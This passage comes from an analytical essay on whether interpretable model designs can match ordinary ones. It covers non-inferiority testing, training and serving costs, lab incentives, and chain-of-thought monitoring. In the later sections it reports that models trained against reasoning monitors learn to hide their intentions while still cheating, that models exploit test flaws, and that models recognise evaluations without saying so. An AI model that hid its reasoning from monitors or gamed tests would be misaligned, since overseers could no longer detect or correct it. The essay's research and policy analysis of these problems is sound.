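Each of these forecasts covers a single design, but a parity claim depends on the difference between two. If both designs use the same data and training method, some forecast errors may cancel out. Nobody has yet shown this for an interpretable design and its baseline.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

A comparison can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the measurement is too noisy. Seven of Zhao's 19 changes scored within two standard deviations (about 0.4 points) of the baseline. Increasing the baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, raised its score by only 1.6 points. A model 0.4 points below the baseline could therefore count as indistinguishable from it while needing roughly 25% more compute to match its score.

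Medical researchers face this problem when a new drug is cheaper or safer than the standard one and only has to be about as effective. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide beforehand how much effectiveness they are willing to lose, called the margin. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference in effectiveness between the drugs, and call the new drug non-inferior only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

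The same method works for loss. Suppose a developer would accept using 10% more training compute for interpretability. With a scaling exponent for compute of 0.060 and a loss of 3.0 nats, the margin, or the largest loss gap the developer would accept, is 0.017 nats. The table shows three possible results.

| Study | Measured gap | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
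| A | 0.010 | −0.010 to 0.030 | No | Not shown |
| B | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.014 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.025 | 0.020 to 0.030 | Yes | No |

Study A finds no significant difference, but it doesn't support a parity claim because the constrained model could still need 18% more compute. Study B does support one, even though it finds that the constrained model is definitely worse, because the developer has already agreed to accept a gap of that size. With noise like that in Narang's baseline, three runs of each design would give an interval of about ±0.011 nats, which is narrow enough to support a parity claim if the true gap is near zero.

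Developers need to set the margin in advance because almost any result counts as parity if the margin is wide enough. The margin also has to apply at the scale of the claim, so a claim about a frontier model requires a forecast of the interpretability penalty at frontier compute, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the slope. An interval from 0.4 to 2.7 would fail any margin below 2.7, even if the small models had identical losses.

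### What an adequate test contains

At each model size, both designs need the same amount of tuning. Wen's results show that a poorly tuned baseline can account for a twofold speed-up, which would be enough to hide the interpretability penalty of several designs in the earlier sections. Small models need particularly thorough tuning. In a small-scale study, Lourie and colleagues found no usable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. A larger share of the possible settings gave nearly optimal results in larger models.

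The designs also need equal training compute, including whatever the readable part uses, or the extra compute will hide some of the performance lost to interpretability. Developers should compare finished runs, because Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls.

Estimating the slope requires models of several widely spaced sizes. Model size and the amount of training text should also vary separately. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) points out that a fit to total compute merges the two into one quantity, and that a data-efficiency law without model size can't represent a speed-up that shrinks as models grow. The amount of text can matter just as much as model size. In Wen's tests, Muon was the best optimizer at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two others overtook it at eight times that ratio.

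Developers should then publish forecasts of the losses of a larger constrained model and a larger baseline before training either. A curve can fit existing results well because someone chose its form after seeing them, and forecasting first prevents this for the new results. The larger run also tests whether the design trains at all at that size. HybridNorm, for example, failed at 3 billion parameters. Repeating runs with different random seeds, at least at the smaller sizes, shows how much of the gap between the models is due to chance.

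Equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on tasks. In their small-scale study, Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever their losses match. This held for pre-norm and post-norm, but Zhao and colleagues found that it failed badly for some architectural changes. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. They found this mismatch mainly in changes to attention's output, so benchmarks are especially important for interpretable designs that alter attention.

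Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On other tasks, scores stayed flat, jumped suddenly or fell as models improved. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They predicted accuracy directly from the training budget for models of up to 17 billion parameters, but only up to 6.7 times beyond the budgets they had fitted. Benchmarks are therefore more useful for checking the larger models than for forecasting frontier ones.

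The comparison should continue after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained nearly 600 small models with Muon or AdamW and then fine-tuned them on narrower datasets. Muon always gave the lower loss at first. But when the initial training was long enough, AdamW's models learned the new material better and forgot less of the old. On mathematics questions, the reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter for 30-million-parameter models and at only 10 for 600-million-parameter models. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, but they show that an advantage in loss can reverse in later training, and sooner in larger models.

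Long agentic tasks, with many steps of tool use, can magnify differences that barely show up on short benchmarks. If one model succeeds at 99.9% of steps and another at 99.8%, and a single error fails the task, the first completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and the second 14%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the difference may be smaller. These tasks also require a model to use a long context, and long-context use was a clear weakness of the Prototype Transformer.

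Finally, developers need to measure interpretability at every size, on the same models whose performance they report. SoLU matched the baseline's loss up to 50 billion parameters, while most of its readability advantage disappeared. Some of the ParityTransformer's interpretability results come from a variant with a higher loss than the one that matched the baseline.

Developers also have to remove the bypass in these tests, because the bypass alone can produce parity. For a model like Steerling-8B or PRISM, they have to train and test a version without the residual and report its loss. For concept layers, they also have to repeat the training with random or scrambled concepts.

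### What smaller groups can show

Few academic groups can afford all of this. Mack and colleagues paid about $640 for a run of roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At that price, a run of 10²³ FLOPs, the size of Marin's largest, would cost about $400,000, and the test requires one for each design. *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, a study of scaling laws, used about 1,000 models and 3 million hours on H100 chips. Even Zhao's team wrote that it could not afford eight more runs at 1.2 billion parameters to repeat four results with extra seeds. If researchers required designs to meet the full standard before taking them seriously, they would probably miss some good ones.

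Lourie and colleagues argue that careful small experiments can answer many questions about architecture. Training one model with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, or 1,024 with 34 million. They compared pre-norm with post-norm in more than 1,500 runs at three model sizes, the largest with 134 million parameters. Together, these runs used about as much compute as training five models with 1 billion parameters. The results favoured pre-norm, which the field had taken nearly three years to settle on.

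Their method relies on both the fitted curve and a check of whether tuning gets easier as the model grows. Post-norm was harder to tune at every size. Zhao and colleagues attribute HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters to its use of post-norm in the MLPs. The benchmark results at 1.2 billion parameters gave no warning of that failure, but a small study of tuning difficulty might have given some.

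Open baselines can reduce the cost further. Marin's models cover compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs and follow a common recipe. A small group could train its constrained design with that recipe and compare it with Marin's models, as long as it tuned the design no more heavily than Marin tuned those models. At Mack's price, training three seeds at each of three budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs would cost about $4,000, not counting tuning.

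Such a study could show that a design is non-inferior at the sizes tested, and it could support a cautious forecast for models about ten times larger. It could also identify designs that aren't worth scaling, because a gap that widens steadily as well-tuned small models get larger is a strong warning. It couldn't establish parity at the frontier. Even if a forecast from 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs held over a factor of 300, as Marin's did, it would reach only about 10²³ FLOPs, and training Grok 4 took about 5,000 times more than that.

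Testing for a bypass takes much less compute than testing scaling. Removing the residual from a finished model requires no training, and retraining a small model without it, or with scrambled concepts, takes about as much compute as training one more seed. Small groups can therefore fully meet this part of the standard at the sizes they train.

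## Whether frontier labs would accept the constraint

Even if parity could be reliably forecast, a readable frontier model would be built only if one of the few companies that can afford to train one chose to do so. These companies have put most of their interpretability research into tools for reading ordinary models. The one structural constraint they have widely adopted, the mixture of experts, saves them compute. They have come closest to accepting a sacrifice for legibility in their effort to keep models' written reasoning readable, and they have made that effort conditional on the sacrifice being small.

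### Why labs prefer to explain finished models

OpenAI describes its sparse models as a complement to post-hoc analysis of dense networks. Sparse models are expensive to train, and OpenAI sees two ways around this. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, so the deployed model would not need to be sparse. The other is to find more efficient ways to train models for interpretability, which it thinks might be easier to put into production.

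Anthropic tried an architectural change with SoLU in 2022 and then turned to methods that leave the model unchanged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent one, which trains two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe one of the model's internal states in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the state.

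Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. Nothing in the method's training explicitly rewards truthful descriptions, but AI agents equipped with it did better than baselines at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, where the correct answer was known.

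An interpretability tool built after the model is finished can't make the product worse. It takes compute to train, but the company can abandon it if it doesn't help. A company that adopts a constrained architecture has to commit its main training run before it knows whether the readable part will be useful.

Adebayo, Guide Labs' chief executive, considers this preference a mistake. His essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026) compares post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves. It cites a study in which fifteen popular explanation methods still produced plausible pictures of what an image classifier was relying on after researchers had randomised its last layer. It also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders with random features can match trained ones on several standard tests. These results are good reasons to distrust explanations that merely look convincing, but they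 are weaker evidence against a method that finds the right answer in tests where that answer is already known.

Researchers at the labs don't regard post-hoc methods as sufficient either. In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote that reverse-engineering models' computations would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable way of overseeing AI agents.

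### The cost of training

The cost of a frontier training run is uncertain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027. The table assumes $500 million for an ordinary run and applies three of the multiples from earlier sections. Its last column compares the extra cost with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

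| Multiple of compute | Where the multiple comes from | Cost of the run | Extra cost as a share of $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | A loss gap of about 1% | $600 million | 0.25% |
| 8 | ParityTransformer, low estimate | $4 billion | 9% |
| 100 | OpenAI's sparse models, low estimate | $50 billion | 124% |

At the upper estimate for sparse models, a multiple of 1,000, the run would cost $500 billion. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire planned spending on compute, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). All these cost estimates assume that the multiples measured in small models hold at frontier scale.

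The final run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs for released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and other research. Some of that work would be the same for any architecture, but a company would have to repeat many experiments with the constrained design, since settings that suit a dense model may not suit a readable one. For a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget, an eightfold increase would raise the total from $5 billion to $8.5 billion if it applied only to final runs, and to $40 billion if it applied to everything.

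### The cost of serving users

AI companies spend amounts on serving users comparable to what they spend on research and training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on serving users that year, with revenue of $4.5 billion.

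How much a constraint would raise serving costs depends on how the developer closes the gap in loss. Training a model of the same size on more text doesn't raise the cost of each answer, but training a larger model does. If the developer splits the extra training compute evenly between model size and training text, an eightfold increase in compute makes the model √8, or about 2.8, times larger. At its 2025 volume of use, Anthropic would then have spent $7.6 billion on serving, far more than its revenue. A 1.2-fold increase makes the model about 10% larger, which would have reduced the company's gross margin from 40% to 34%.

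The ParityTransformer would probably do better than this calculation suggests. Most of its eightfold overhead comes from needing more training text, and at the larger size, training took only 22% longer per token. If generating text is slowed by the same amount, Anthropic's serving bill would have been about $3.3 billion. OpenAI's sparse models would do much worse, because they are as inefficient to run as they are to train.

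Falling prices make these multiples look less severe. Roodman (2026) calculates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, serving costs 2.8 times as high amount to a delay of about five months, and costs 100 times as high to one of less than two years.

But competitors' prices fall at the same time. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, describes developers competing on cost as much as on intelligence, with mid-tier models offering 90% of a flagship's capability for a sixth of the cost. Customers who already find flagships expensive are unlikely to pay nearly three times as much for the same answers unless they have a use for the explanation.

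### Readable reasoning as a precedent

Most frontier models now reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought partly shows how the model reached its answer, and an automated monitor can search it for signs of misbehaviour. For example, models that exploit flaws in a test sometimes write "Let's hack" first.

Korbak and colleagues explain why the text of a model's reasoning is informative. Information moves in one direction through a transformer's fixed number of layers, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again. Any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models also learn from human writing to use words in their ordinary senses, so people can usually follow the reasoning.

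The chain of thought resembles the readable layers of interpretable designs and has similar weaknesses. A model can do short pieces of reasoning inside its layers without writing them out, and the words it does write could acquire hidden meanings, much as concept scores can carry information unrelated to their names.

However, the economics are different because writing out the steps makes models much better at hard problems. Developers got readable reasoning as a side effect of a method they wanted anyway. They don't have to decide whether readability is worth a sacrifice unless a less readable method would work better or cost less.

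OpenAI's researchers call this sacrifice the "monitorability tax" and have used the term for two kinds. *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, uses it for giving up a training method in which a model is penalised whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning. This method can improve the model's behaviour at first, but with too much of it, the model learns to hide its intentions while still cheating at a significant rate. A developer may therefore have to avoid training strongly on the chain of thought, despite the short-term gains.

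OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applies the term to a choice between models. The researchers trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, all with the same kind of reinforcement learning. They measured how well a monitor could predict properties of each model's behaviour, such as whether it had relied on a hint. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more compute per answer. Given as much compute as the small model, the larger one could reason for longer and be slightly more capable.

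OpenAI wrote that accepting such a tax may become necessary to deploy models safely, but it did not promise to do so. The measurements are also preliminary, since the researchers trained each model only once and one model was well off the trend. If the pattern holds, though, models will be harder to keep legible as developers scale them up, because larger models can do more of their reasoning before they write anything.

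### What developers have promised and given up

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to follow during training. It might also reconsider an architecture that doesn't need readable reasoning, or explain publicly why it went ahead. The authors wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything.

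The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, recommends in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that have to reason in text until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Other considerations may override this advice. The forum's example gives up a little capability to keep reasoning much more legible, so a constraint that raises loss by 1% might meet this standard, but one that multiplies compute by eight almost certainly wouldn't.

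OpenAI used stronger language. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al.) called readable reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy and released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure it.

Less than five months later, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that identifies the technique as "recurrent depth". A model of this kind runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before it has to write anything down. Korbak and colleagues had named such architectures as a threat to monitoring, and their co-authors included OpenAI's Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki. Another co-author, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, responded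 that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as quoted by Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

The report doesn't establish how much of Astra's reasoning is unreadable, and a model with recurrent depth can still write out much of its reasoning. But if the report is accurate, OpenAI risked making the model's reasoning less legible to improve performance. Adopting an interpretable architecture would require a lab to prioritize legibility even though performance might suffer.

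Developers have also been slow to disclose how readable their models are, although doing so takes far less effort than changing an architecture. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two measures that need only a fixed prompt and a capable language model as a grader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four.

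Other safety commitments have also proved sensitive to competition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Adopting an architecture that needs much more compute would be a similar sacrifice, since a company that was alone in needing eight times the compute would fall roughly 16 months behind.

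### Who might pay for legibility

One potential use is in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines how a developer could base one on readable reasoning. The developer would have to keep the reasoning monitorable or train another model to translate it into monitorable text. The developer would also have to show that the original model can't cause a catastrophe through what it computes in a single pass, without written reasoning.

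An interpretable architecture could provide evidence for that last point, and it would become more valuable if frontier models did more of their reasoning inside their layers. But Steerling-8B and PRISM would show little about the steps leading to their readable final layer, so a developer would probably need one of the more expensive designs.

Business customers may also want interpretable models. In an article on OpenAI's sparse models, VentureBeat argues that companies need to understand how a model decides before they trust it with consequential decisions. Adebayo lists legal discovery, screening job candidates and assisting clinicians as uses that require reliability and accountability.

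Adebayo also argues that readable models are easier to correct. Suppressing the responsible concepts in Steerling reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples, but 29% is still far too high for most products. Tracing an answer to particular concepts and training documents could help a company worried about liability find and fix the cause of a harmful output. The same records could also help someone suing the company prove where the fault lay.

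Some existing laws create demand for explanations without requiring an interpretable architecture. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. American lenders must tell applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. Under either rule, a company can try to meet its obligation with a simple model, an interpretable network or a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary network.

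Governments could also act directly to make models more legible. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo examine how governments could keep models' reasoning readable, which they argue could become increasingly important for public safety as companies use AI in higher-stakes settings. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove the main competitive objection, since no company would fall behind its rivals by complying. But legislators would find it hard to write such a requirement for interpretable architectures, because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether a network is readable.

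Developers may also doubt they would get enough in return. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and on monitoring chains of thought because "detection is not prevention". A company that can see a dangerous tendency in its model still needs a way to remove it. Interpretable designs partly address this by exposing parts of the model that a user can edit, but Steerling's concepts steered its output only about as well as an ordinary prompt.

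### Adopting part of the idea

Several uses of interpretable designs would avoid most of these costs. The most developed proposal is OpenAI's, for a sparse research model at the level of GPT-3, which Gao thinks could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. If a run the size of Grok 4's costs $500 million, this model would cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. That is less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute each year, so a large developer could afford it, but researchers would still need to learn how to keep sparse models interpretable at that size. OpenAI's bridges would also leave the deployed model unchanged, but the company has tried them only on very small models.

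A developer could instead add a concept layer near the end of an otherwise ordinary model, as researchers have done with image classifiers and Guide Labs did with Steerling. At Steerling's overhead of about 3%, the layer's compute would add $15 million to a $500 million training run, which a frontier company could easily afford. A company that wanted every prediction to pass through concepts, without a residual, would probably pay much more.

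Interpretable models may find their first customers in fields that don't need frontier capability. VentureBeat notes that businesses increasingly use small models, and Guide Labs has published Steerling's weights and code, but Adebayo's essay doesn't name a hospital, bank or law firm that has deployed the model. In medicine, the knee X-ray experiments suggest that a concept bottleneck can match an ordinary network when specialists already agree on what to look for. In lending, where the inputs are mostly meaningful numbers such as income and past defaults, Rudin's argument for short, readable rules applies directly. A bank or hospital with such a task can compare a readable model with an ordinary one on its own data, at the size it intends to use, so it doesn't need to extrapolate.
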